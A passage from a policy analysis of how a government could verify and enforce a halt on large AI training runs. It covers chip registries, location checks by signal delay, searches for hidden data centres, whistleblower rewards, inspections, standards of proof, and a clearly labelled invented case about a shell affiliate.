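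A single government would have less control than this regime relies on, because most of the factories are in other countries. It could probably still require chips to be registered before anyone imported or installed them.

### Checking location by signal delay

A registry entry gives a chip's location when the entry was filed. Location verification tests whether the chip is still at or near that location. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the signed reply takes to arrive.

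No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip's reply reaches a server four milliseconds after the server sent its request, the signal travelled at most 1,200 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 600 kilometres of the server. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is about 400 kilometres. A chip that answers a server in Singapore this quickly cannot be in mainland China, though it could be across the border in Malaysia.

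A fast reply proves that the chip is close, but a slow one doesn't prove that it is far away, because busy networks and indirect cable routes also cause delay. Each millisecond that the chip might take to prepare its reply adds as much as 150 kilometres of uncertainty about its location. The method is therefore better at confirming which country a chip is in than which building, unless the trusted server is on the same site. A chip that is broken or switched off cannot reply, so the rule has to require a successful reply at regular intervals, and officials have to follow up when replies stop.

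All of this depends on the chip keeping its key secret, because if someone could copy the key, another machine could answer in the chip's place. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists unsolved technical problems and severe security challenges among the drawbacks of relying on features built into chips, and warns that owners may have to replace insecure chips. Replacement would be slow and expensive, since some 20 million chips have already been made. Monitoring devices outside the chip can be added to older hardware, but only after officials know where it is.

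A developer could also pass every location test while training a forbidden model in its own declared data centre, because the tests do not show what the hardware is used for. Under a halt, the tests would mainly help keep the registry accurate between visits.

### Nvidia's tracking software

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require non-US "neoclouds", newer companies that rent out AI chips, to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026). That is about 0.5 per cent of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count.

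Fleet Intelligence estimates a chip's location from server data and communication delays, as EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) explains. It runs on the customer's servers and does not place a locator or remote off switch in the chip, according to World Journal's Chinese-language report *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Customers use its data to show auditors that they have complied.

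Software that operators install can confirm what honest operators declare and should save inspectors a lot of routine work, but it won't find chips whose holders never install it. Nvidia also plans to visit customers after delivery, but it has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties it will impose, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

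### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require some form of chip tracking under US law, but it was still a bill in early December 2026. Its sponsors introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026. Supporters hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

Reports disagree about how far the bills have got. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported on 11 November that the Senate's version of the defence bill already included the act. Two days later, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) described it as one of three chip bills being considered for inclusion. Congress was still considering location trackers on 3 December, according to Marketplace's *The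 Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). An advocate of tighter rules quoted in that article put the chance that at least a couple of the pending measures would pass at up to 65 per cent.

The bill's wording has also changed. An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2025) would have required a mechanism "that permits location verification" before anyone exported a covered chip. The version that the Foreign Affairs Committee passed allows several kinds of mechanism, including periodic audits at the buyer's site, and leaves the choice to the Commerce Department. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that an operator can prepare for an audit it expects. Rehman disclaims legal expertise, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that the objection is sound.

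Signal-based checks would be the hardest option to evade, and a research centre concluded in September that they would also be the cheapest, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which relays reporting by MIT Technology Review. The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. Nvidia's wider use of Fleet Intelligence makes the claim that the requirements may be infeasible harder to believe, but "untested" still seems fair because customers who cooperate do little to test the system's security.

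Even if Congress passed the act, it would fill only part of the gap in a domestic halt. The March text covers chips exported or transferred abroad, but not those in American data centres. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and foreign buyers could use that time to stock up on chips without the mechanism. The act would help officials to locate a diverted chip but not to disable it.

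Foster plans to propose a stricter bill next year that would require advanced processors to have a licence to operate. Each chip would check its licence before connecting. This would be much better for enforcing a halt because officials could withhold licences, but it would still depend on chips designed to make the check.

### Where physical searches fail

If the registry and the tracking of new chips leave some hardware unaccounted for, officials have to look for the buildings that house it. They can search satellite images for cooling equipment and utility records for large, steady electricity loads. Both methods mostly work for a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draws about 10 megawatts, but they work much less well for smaller sites.

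Smaller sites are harder to identify from their cooling equipment, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or a large water-cooled plant. Towers look odd beside a building that small, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 43 per cent of larger buildings. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled machines like those on hospitals and supermarkets. A site with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning.

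Power records also can't reliably identify data centres, because some other sites use electricity just as steadily. Data centres run day and night, whereas most businesses use much less electricity at night, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could also come from a paper mill, a metal smelter or one of at least 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States. At one megawatt the alternatives include hotels and cold-storage warehouses, and at a tenth of a megawatt there are too many to check. Utility records also miss sites that generate their own electricity, although generators and fuel leave purchase records.

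The last column of the table assumes, as before, that chips sustain 40 per cent of an H100's top speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power draw | Satellite images | Power records | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly work, because the cooling equipment is unusual for the building's size | Show a large, steady load, but other industries have them too | About 1 month |
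| 1,000 | 1 MW | Weak, because the cooling equipment is common | Weak, because many ordinary businesses look similar | About 10 months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign | About 8 years |

These sizes matter when choosing a compute threshold. To finish a training run within a year, an organisation would need about 8,000 H100s to reach 10^26 FLOP, about 800 to reach 10^25, and only about 80 to reach 10^24. Physical searches could therefore help considerably to enforce a limit of 10^26 FLOP, but they would contribute little at 10^25 and almost nothing at 10^24, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Splitting a run between sites would make each site smaller still.

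The figure of 10 megawatts comes largely from one small study by Joshua Clymer, who tested a program that identifies data centres. The program found every data centre in the sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts). Four sites are too few to support a firm conclusion, because a method that finds half of all small data centres would still miss all four about one time in sixteen.

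Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis. They add that smaller sites may be detectable with more effort, and that intelligence agencies may have abilities they don't publish. But the estimates assume that nobody is trying to disguise the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think officials cannot rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the largest would be difficult to conceal.

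Unlike a foreign government, a national regulator can order utilities to hand over their records and can fly aircraft over its own territory. Aerial images are sharper than satellite images but still show only the outside of a building. Sensors that pick up vibration or noise have to be close to the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion about a site, especially an underground one, but cannot be used to search a whole country.

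### Underwater data centres

A state might also try to hide a large cluster on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines whether 100,000 H100-equivalents could train a frontier model there. Seawater would cool the chips well, and existing types of submarine cable could deliver the 150 to 200 megawatts required.

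Repairs would be the main obstacle to running a large cluster under water. When Meta trained a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would stop about every half-hour. Many repairs require someone to unplug a connector or clean a fibre, which nobody can do inside a sealed underwater capsule. In Microsoft's two-year trial off Orkney, servers failed at about an eighth of the rate on land, but the capsule held only 864 servers and no GPUs. Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could make up for failures with a lot of spare equipment, if it cared more about secrecy than about cost or speed.

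Such a site would be difficult to find once it was operating. In most coastal waters, the heat would disperse before it formed a recognisable warm patch on the surface. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres to pick up the hum of the site's electrical equipment, which would resemble that of ships, wind farms and pumping stations.

Construction is much easier to detect. Only a limited number of shipyards can make the capsules, which are pressure vessels, and perhaps only 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cables. Commercial ships broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can find ships that have stopped broadcasting. Large training runs would also need frequent maintenance, so ships would probably return repeatedly to the same place.

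But a cable laid before monitoring began would no longer attract attention. Officials would therefore need to watch shipyards and cable ships during the notice period, or at least keep satellite images and ship-tracking data to review later. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites much less likely than underground facilities or ordinary industrial buildings, where technicians can reach the machines. A regulator with limited staff should probably concentrate on buildings.

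### When most flagged sites are innocent

As with the warning signs for nominee owners, a single test for hidden sites will mostly flag innocent ones. Suppose officials screen 20,000 candidate sites, five of which are violators. (This number of sites is realistic, since Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 megawatts worldwide.) If the test catches 90 per cent of violators and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other sites, it will flag on average 4.5 violators and about 200 innocent sites, so about 2 per cent of those flagged will be violators.

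Officials then apply a second, equally accurate test to the flagged sites. If its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first test, about four violators and two innocent sites remain, so about 67 per cent of those remaining are violators. But the two tests together miss about one violator in five.

The table shows that the improvement shrinks quickly if the tests are not independent and the second repeats some of the first one's false alarms.

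| Tests applied | Violators flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Violators as a share of flagged sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test only | 4.5 | 200 | 2 per cent |
| Both, with unrelated mistakes | 4 | 2 | 67 per cent |
| Both, repeating a tenth of the false alarms | 4 | 20 | 17 per cent |
| Both, repeating half of the false alarms | 4 | 100 | 4 per cent |

Satellite images and power records can fail on the same buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten treat the two as independent because a building that looks normal may still use an abnormal amount of electricity. That is true of some buildings, but a cold-storage warehouse has both heavy cooling equipment and a steady load, so both tests would tend to flag it wrongly. Both methods also weaken at the same sizes, so a violator small enough to escape one will probably escape the other.

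Evidence of a different kind, such as sales records for AI chips, would help more. A cold-storage warehouse has no reason to buy AI chips, so checking flagged sites against these records should remove most of the false alarms that the two physical methods share. It would help less with missed violators, because an organisation careful enough to disguise its building would probably have kept its name off the sales records too.

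Officials can also follow up with inexpensive questions, such as what each occupier does and who its customers are. They could reasonably put these questions to 200 occupiers, whereas searching all 200 buildings would be expensive and unfair to nearly all the occupiers.

### Checking that declared hardware does declared work

Most AI chips would probably be in declared facilities, doing work the halt permits. Inspectors can check that work with cameras, power meters and network measurements, and by rerunning part of it.

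To let inspectors rerun parts of its training, a developer saves copies of the model at regular intervals and sends the regulator a digital fingerprint of each one at the time, so that nobody can invent a different history later. An inspector picks some intervals at random, repeats the training from the saved copy with the declared code and data, and checks whether the result matches the next copy. If the developer has falsified 5 per cent of the intervals, a random sample of 60 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them. The inspector has to allow for small differences, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different machines, and needs a secure computer, since the model and data may be valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool such reruns as an unsolved problem.

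A successful rerun shows that the declared work took place, but not that the chips did nothing else. Inspectors must therefore compare the total declared work with what the facility could have done. If a site with 10,000 H100s could have performed 10^25 FLOP in a month and the operator declares 7 × 10^24, the remaining 3 × 10^24 could be idle time or a hidden training run three times MIRI's limit.

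The accuracy of this comparison depends on the estimate of how efficiently the chips ran. If the inspector knows only that they ran at between 35 and 45 per cent of their maximum speed, the facility's possible total varies by about 2.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is more than the largest training run that MIRI's draft would allow. This uncertainty would matter much less under a limit of 10^26 FLOP. Under a low limit, inspectors would need better measurements, or would have to require operators to switch off unused chips and prove that the chips had stayed off.

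### How far experts trust these checks

Baker and colleagues are fairly optimistic about verification. They describe six layers of checks: security features in the chips, devices that monitor traffic between chips, sensors that measure things such as power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence work. They think a full version of any one layer could verify compliance on its own, and they found a plausible answer to every practical problem they identified. Ben Harack and colleagues at the University of Oxford propose a similar combination. According to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison, it includes inspectors, cameras, monitoring inside and outside the chips, a location registry and satellite surveillance.

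Baker and colleagues' optimism depends on substantial progress in research and infrastructure. Until then, they expect that evaders could get round the technical layers. Nobody has yet built or thoroughly tested many of the devices. Their study is a working paper that had not been formally peer reviewed. It considers only uses of thousands of AI chips over several months, so their confidence does not extend to a small hidden site.

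Sceptics worry most about small hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that officials could control a known facility, by cutting off its power if necessary, but doubt that anyone could reliably find unknown ones as thresholds fall. Scher has a similar doubt about the smallest clusters. The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members would bear much of the cost of chip tracking, instead questions whether it will work at all.

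The two groups of researchers therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Regulators seem able to verify large declared data centres in time, if governments pay for the technology. Physical searches will probably miss hidden sites with fewer than about 1,000 H100-equivalents, however much governments spend in the next few years, so a regulator would have to rely on chip records to notice that the hardware was missing.

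If a halt began soon, regulators would not have most of the new devices. Baker and colleagues consider the three layers that depend on people the most readily available, because they need little or no new technology. But they are less sure how well these layers would work, since that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

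## Using insiders, money trails and inspections to prove a case

Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work can supply evidence that chip records and power meters can't. Records may show that a building holds 5,000 undeclared chips, but a prosecutor usually also has to prove that someone knew about the chips and chose not to declare them. The people who worked there are often the best witnesses to that.

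### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

In 2010 Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, to pay people who report violations. If the sanctions exceed $1 million, whistleblowers get 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected, according to the SEC's *FY25 Annual Whistleblower Report*. Scher says the total paid so far is more than $2 billion. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2016 case in which three people revealed that Merrill Lynch had misused up to $58 billion a day of customers' money. The bank paid $415 million to settle, and the whistleblowers received $83 million of it.

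The programme's payments fell from $600 million in fiscal year 2023 to $255 million in 2024 and $60 million in 2025, according to Whistleblower Network News' *SEC Annual Report Confirms Decline in Whistleblower Award Payments*. Part of the fall is chance, since a single award of $279 million inflated the 2023 total. But Financial Planning's *SEC finds little to celebrate in record $18B penalty haul* reports that the SEC also brought 22 per cent fewer enforcement actions in 2025. Tips rose to about 27,000, according to Phillips & Cohen, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, but only 48 people received awards that year, mostly for earlier tips. A reward scheme for an AI halt would therefore need enough investigators to follow up the reports it attracted. The effect of the rewards themselves is also hard to measure, because some recipients would have come forward without them.

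The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would create a similar programme at BIS for export-control violations. Under the House version, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, whistleblowers would receive 10 to 30 per cent of fines above $1 million, and would not need to be US citizens. Including non-citizens is sensible, since many of the people who handle diverted chips work in Southeast Asia. Whistleblowers could also sue an employer that retaliated against them.

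The Senate passed the bill unanimously in May 2026 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China*, 2026). A House committee had approved a companion bill in April, but Congress Docket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* listed no vote by the full House as of June. In November, neither The Korea Times nor Lau and colleagues named the bill among the chip measures lawmakers wanted to add to the annual defence bill. Like the Remote Access Security Act, it will lapse if Congress does not pass it by January 2027.

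Even if the bill passed, it would pay nothing to an engineer who reported a forbidden training run on lawfully bought chips, because it covers only export violations. Rahman suggests a parallel programme for unauthorised training. Paying informants a percentage of the fine may not suit that programme, because a small ideological group might have no money to pay a fine, and the most useful tip would stop a run early, before it had made any money. A fixed minimum award from public funds would deal with both problems.

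AI staff also need protection from their employers. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements under which they could lose shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. A halt statute should cancel any contract term that stops someone from reporting to the regulator. California's SB 53 forbids such terms, but its special protection covers only employees who assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. The technicians who install and repair the hardware must rely on more general laws, although they would be among the most useful witnesses to a training run split across many sites.

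An employer might also stop its staff from contacting the regulator. Wasil and colleagues therefore suggest that inspectors regularly interview employees in person. If inspectors talk to everyone, the employer also can't easily tell who reported something.

These measures are of little use inside a foreign state programme, where a whistleblower may risk prison and cannot rely on another country's employment law. Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. That might persuade some people to come forward, but it could take years. The Soviet biological weapons programme had operated for fifteen years before Vladimir Pasechnik defected.

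### How many people know

Someone is much more likely to report a project if many people are involved. Suppose each insider independently has a 0.5 per cent chance of reporting it in any year. This rate is invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real one. The chance that nobody reports the project within a year is then 0.995 raised to the power of the number of insiders. The chance of at least one report is therefore about 22 per cent with 50 insiders and 92 per cent with 500.

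However, colleagues do not decide independently, because they hear the same assurances from the same managers and lawyers. Suppose there is an even chance that the managers have convinced everyone the project is legal, in which case nobody reports it. Otherwise, each insider has a 1 per cent chance of reporting it. The average is still 0.5 per cent per person, but a large project is much less likely to be reported than if its insiders decided independently.

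| Insiders | Chance of a report within a year, if they decide independently | Chance if they share the same assurances |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 per cent | 2 per cent |
| 50 | 22 per cent | 20 per cent |
| 500 | 92 per cent | 50 per cent |

Waiting another year would raise the independent figure for 500 insiders to more than 99 per cent, but the shared figure would stay at 50 per cent. Regulators should therefore try to change what everyone in a project believes, for example by publishing clear examples of forbidden work and sending them directly to AI staff. Scher proposes this kind of outreach, which might do more than a larger reward because people who think their project is legal see nothing to report.

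A project can also employ many people without telling most of them what it is for. If only 50 of 500 employees understand the work, the independent estimate falls back to 22 per cent. If AI systems come to do most of the research, as Scher expects, even a large project may have few human insiders.

Smaller training runs need fewer technicians, so fewer people could report them. In Rahman's simulation, a run of 10^24 FLOP needs two unregistered sites, a run of 10^25 needs 34, and a run of 10^26 needs about 4,700. Whistleblowing therefore becomes less effective at the same low compute thresholds as physical searches, even though Koopmanschap and Barten suggest it for finding hardware that those searches miss.

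There seems to be no reliable published estimate of how long it would take to detect a covert AI project. Rahman argues that the risk of discovery accumulates over time and would push evaders towards shorter runs, but does not quantify that risk. In the independent model above, half of the projects with 500 insiders would be reported within about three months, and half of those with 50 within about three years. Both figures depend entirely on the invented rate.

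Nuclear inspectors aim for about a 90 per cent chance of detecting a significant diversion of nuclear material, a target that *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) uses in its modelling. But this is a design goal for material that inspectors already monitor. It is little guide to their chance of finding secret facilities, or to an AI regulator's chance of finding hidden projects.

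### Money and purchases

Payments leave records with banks and suppliers, who often have no stake in the project. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury when a transaction appears to have no lawful purpose. Wasil and colleagues describe a report from the early 2010s that led investigators to uncover an international bribery scheme and seize more than $100 million. They suggest that banks could also flag unusual purchases of AI hardware, and that officials could compare these reports with customs data.

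Banks already file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, so a vague instruction to watch for AI purchases would mostly add to that volume. Officials could instead describe a few specific patterns, such as a company with no computing business paying a chip distributor, or a buyer that receives money from a regulated developer a few days before placing an order. The timing was similar in the Operation Gatekeeper case, where Hao Global received a payment two days before it paid a deposit for chips.

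Large projects should be easier to detect through their spending. Rahman estimates that matching the computation used to train Llama 3.1-405B, a large model Meta released in 2024, would take about $441 million of hardware spread over small sites. Rahman expects investigators to easily detect spending of that size by a private organisation in a market economy. That seems right for a new company with no other business, but a large cloud provider might spend as much on lawful hardware every week. The $1.6 million needed for 10^24 FLOP would look like an ordinary equipment purchase at many companies. A state can also pay for hardware from a secret budget.

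Regulators can also question buyers before a sale. Under the Blue Lantern programme, the US State Department checks buyers of American weapons before it grants a licence, before shipment and after delivery. Similar checks on large chip purchases would make buyers state on record where the chips were going and what they were for. If that statement proved false, investigators could use it as evidence of intent.

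Financial records can establish who paid for a cluster and sometimes who controls it, but not what it computed. They mainly help investigators decide whom to interview and which technical records to demand.

### Checking limits on research

Limits on research are harder to check than limits on hardware. Scher's catalogue, published in June 2026, contains 28 mechanisms: eight for covert projects, twelve for organisations that have declared themselves, five for declared chips and three for stopping the spread of AI systems and methods. Scher informally ranks the mechanisms within each group by their benefits and drawbacks. Whistleblowers come first for covert projects, and automated review of computer code comes first for declared organisations.

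The seven below seem most useful to a regulator dealing with pre-positioned organisations.

| Mechanism | What it could contribute | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews with researchers | Accounts of work done after the ban, and contradictions between colleagues | Ready, though lie detectors are unreliable |
| Signed statements from several employees | Named people who become liable if they lied | Ready and cheap, but weak against a skilled evader |
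| Records kept for inspectors | A history of experiments, meetings and decisions | Ready, but the organisation writes the records |
| Resident auditors | Daily observation | US nuclear plants have had them since 1978; AI would need new specialists |
| AI-assisted code review | Signs of forbidden experiments in a company's code | Not ready: inspectors can't yet be sure that it covers all the code or resists tricks |
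| Review of training on monitored chips | New methods that may come from secret research | Needs broad monitoring of large clusters |
| Automatic classification of chip activity | Signs of forbidden experiments | Needs more research, especially where the legal definition is complicated |

Scher proposes asking at least five people from different divisions to sign statements. A dishonest manager can simply sign, but an investigator could learn a lot from someone who refused. American law already uses a version of this for companies' financial reports, which chief executives and finance chiefs have had to certify personally since 2002. They can go to prison for certifying false ones.

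A group might develop an algorithm on a few chips that inspectors never find, but it would probably want a much larger cluster to train a model with it. If inspectors review the training methods used on all large clusters they know of, they might notice one that nobody has published or declared. They would miss it if the group also had a large secret cluster, and some of the unfamiliar methods they found would come from permitted research.

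Several of the other mechanisms raise civil liberties concerns, including monitoring software on researchers' computers, secure workplaces without personal phones, and sting operations. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers for surveillance or political repression, and considers whistleblower programmes among the least risky mechanisms. A national legislature would be wise to start with interviews, record-keeping and signed statements, and to ask for evidence that these had failed before approving anything more intrusive.

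### Which measures work against whom

Rahman has rated six measures against the splitting of a training run across small sites. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, not test results.

| Measure | Against non-state evaders | Against states | Burden on others | Recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Whistleblower programmes | High | Low | Very low | Yes |
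| Memory threshold for registration | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Challenge inspections | Medium | Medium | Low | Yes |
| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme | No |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | No |

Rahman rates no measure as highly effective against a state, and concludes that no single measure would defeat a determined state. The measures should work better together because they support one another. For example, a memory threshold makes whistleblowing more effective by forcing an evader to use more sites.

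The high rating for whistleblowers is probably too generous for the smallest runs, because they need few people. The rating for the chip registry depends on location checks that most existing chips do not support. In the first years of a halt, a regulator would therefore need to rely more on insiders and inspections than the table suggests.

### Challenge inspections

Governments have argued for decades about challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to sites where officials suspect a violation. In early 1963 the Soviet Union and the United States were negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests. Both knew that some on-site inspections would be necessary, because earthquake sensors could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake. The Soviet Union offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. According to War on the Rocks, both numbers were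 political judgements about how much uncertainty a government could accept, rather than technical calculations. The talks failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests.

Later agreements allowed more inspection. Rahman cites as a precedent 18 inspections a year between the United States and Russia from 2011 to 2022, but 18 was the yearly maximum for each side under the New START treaty, and inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic. Inspectors also visited only declared bases, so the treaty is a better precedent for checking known data centres than for searching suspected ones. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a closer precedent for searching suspected sites, since it lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, with no right of refusal. No government has used this power since the convention took effect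 in 1997. A demand amounts to a public accusation, and the accuser will be embarrassed if inspectors find nothing.

A domestic regulator would face fewer diplomatic obstacles but more legal ones. In the United States, an official normally needs a warrant to enter business premises if the owner refuses. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court applied this rule to workplace safety inspections, but allowed judges to grant such warrants on less evidence than a criminal search requires. Legislators could make consent to inspection a condition of every licence, but this would not cover an organisation that never applied for one.

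Inspectors would find little through random visits alone. If a country had 1,000 declared sites and inspectors chose 18 a year at random, each site would have less than a 2 per cent chance of a visit that year. Inspectors should make most visits to sites where other evidence suggests a violation, but keep some random so that every site risks a visit. Short notice matters for both kinds of visit, because the dummy servers in the Super Micro case were allegedly ready before the inspectors came.

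A visit to one small site may also fail to prove that it is part of a larger run, since the owner can deny any link. The records there might lead officials to the other sites, but a well-designed run can continue after losing one. Officials who suspect a network should therefore visit several sites on the same day.

### Inspecting without taking secrets

Companies and governments have good reasons to resist inspectors. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, an inspector may ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and what they computed. The answers could help a competitor copy the company's methods, or show a foreign government how quickly the country could mobilise its computing power. According to War on the Rocks, better analysis adds to this risk, because the tools that detect a forbidden run can also work out a laboratory's research schedule from a series of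 harmless-looking reports. An adversary could also store the data and analyse it later with better tools.

The article proposes a design requirement called "filterability". Inspectors should be able to check compliance without learning the site's other secrets, and the inspected party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. For example, a secure computer on the site might analyse the full records and report only whether any run exceeded the limit. According to the article, nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

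A domestic regulator has an easier task because it is not a military rival. It can use managed access, in which the company covers unrelated equipment and documents while inspectors see what they need. A judge can settle disputes. Inspectors should also agree not to work for competitors for some years. Some risk of leaks would remain, and a regulator that denied this would probably lose honest companies' cooperation.

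### Standards of proof and the cost of mistakes

A regulator needs less evidence to ask a question than to send someone to prison. The law should state the standard of evidence for each step in advance, so that officials do not set it under pressure during a case.

| Step | Suggested standard |
|---|---|
| Information request | A specific reason that officials write down |
| Inspection | Reasonable grounds, accepted by a judge if the owner refuses |
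| Temporary order to stop training | Strong grounds and a risk of serious harm, with a court hearing within days |
| Fine or loss of a licence | More likely than not |
| Prison | Beyond reasonable doubt |

The standard of proof for fines is low enough that many innocent companies could be fined. If a regulator fined 100 companies, each 60 per cent likely to be guilty, about 40 of them would be innocent. This may be tolerable for small fines over missing paperwork, but legislators might prefer the intermediate standard that American courts call "clear and convincing evidence" for fines that could close a company.

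Baker and colleagues note that an international agreement could treat refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors do, or as a violation in itself. The second option is safer in domestic law. American companies have no right to withhold records on the ground that they are incriminating, so a court can fine a company that refuses to hand them over. Individuals, however, can refuse to testify against themselves, and a criminal court is not allowed to hold their silence against them.

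Amnesty can bring out evidence that officials would not otherwise find. The US Justice Department promises immunity to the first company that confesses to a price-fixing cartel, provided that it stops and cooperates. The other members get no such promise, so each has a reason to confess first. Regulators enforcing a halt could make the same offer to parties that split a training run between them. They could also give owners of hidden chips perhaps 90 days to declare them without a penalty.

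If companies expected a generous amnesty, they might hide chips and decide later whether to declare them. An owner who came forward should therefore have to place the chips under monitoring and surrender any forbidden model. The amnesty should also exclude anyone already under investigation.

Penalties should punish a violation and also remove its benefit. The Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, has ordered companies to delete algorithms they built with improperly collected data. A court could similarly order a developer to delete a forbidden model, but could never be certain that no copy remained. Seizing the chips would be easier to verify. Fines and prison sentences should depend on intent, so that a university that miscounts its chips is not punished like a manager who hides them.

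False accusations can do serious harm. In January 2021 federal agents arrested Gang Chen, an engineering professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for allegedly hiding ties to China, and prosecutors dropped the charges a year later. An AI regulator could easily repeat this mistake, because many leading AI researchers were born in China and their foreign contacts are usually innocent. Companies can also suffer. A company whose 2,000 H100s stood idle for three months would lose nearly $9 million in revenue at an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, which could ruin a new business. Competitors or angry former employees may also send false tips, so officials should check a tip against other evidence before naming anyone.

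Megaspeed has been under investigation for two years. The Justice Department now leads the inquiry that Commerce began in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*, but has announced no charges. The company, now on a blacklist, has either had two years to divert more chips or spent them under suspicion for something it did not do. Lau and colleagues, citing the New York Times, say Commerce handed over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted its agents, though a spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Written deadlines and reasons for each transfer would make it easier to tell whether a company had influenced a case.

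Appeals have to be quick for similar reasons. If an appeal suspends an order to stop training, a developer can finish the model before the appeal is decided. But if the order stays in force during a year-long appeal, an innocent company may go out of business before it can win. One compromise is to keep the order in force, postpone any fine, hold the hearing within about 30 days, and compensate the company if the regulator loses.

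### An invented case

The companies and events in this case are invented. On 1 March a government announces a halt that takes effect on 1 September. It forbids training any model beyond a total of 10^25 FLOP, including computation done before September, and it treats affiliates' hardware as one holding. Orrin, a large developer, stops a training run at 7 × 10^24 FLOP and gives the regulator a digital fingerprint of the last checkpoint, as the law requires.

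In May a former finance manager at Orrin founds a company called Larkfield, which buys 2,000 H100s from Orrin and hires 40 of Orrin's engineers. Both companies declare the sale. Larkfield tells the regulator that it will run medical models for hospitals. This is plausible because Orrin has chips it can no longer use and its engineers need work. The regulator records the sale and takes no action.

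In early November a technician reports that Larkfield's machines are always busy although the hospitals seem to use few of them. The regulator sends Larkfield an information request and orders it to preserve its records. The replies partly support the company. It paid close to the market price, and two hospital groups confirm that they are customers. Their work occupies about 600 chips. Larkfield says the other 1,400 are spare capacity for future customers, but idle chips use much less power than busy ones, and the electricity bills have been close to the site's maximum since September. If the bills had matched the hospitals' use, the regulator should have closed the case and told Larkfield so.

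Larkfield then says its engineers use the spare chips to fine-tune medical models, which the halt allows. This would explain the electricity, so the regulator turns to ownership. It finds that Orrin lent Larkfield 90 per cent of the purchase price, as sellers often do. But Orrin can also buy Larkfield back for a fixed sum when the halt ends, and Larkfield needs Orrin's consent to rent out more than half of the chips. Orrin says both terms protect its loan.

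The regulator asks two banks that finance data centres whether such terms are normal. They reply that a lender would want a claim on the chips and perhaps a veto over selling them, but would have little reason to restrict paying customers, who help the borrower repay. The option to buy Larkfield would also remain after the loan was repaid. The regulator decides that Orrin more likely than not controls Larkfield, and counts the chips as Orrin's. It still has no proof of forbidden training, since an affiliate of Orrin may lawfully serve hospitals.

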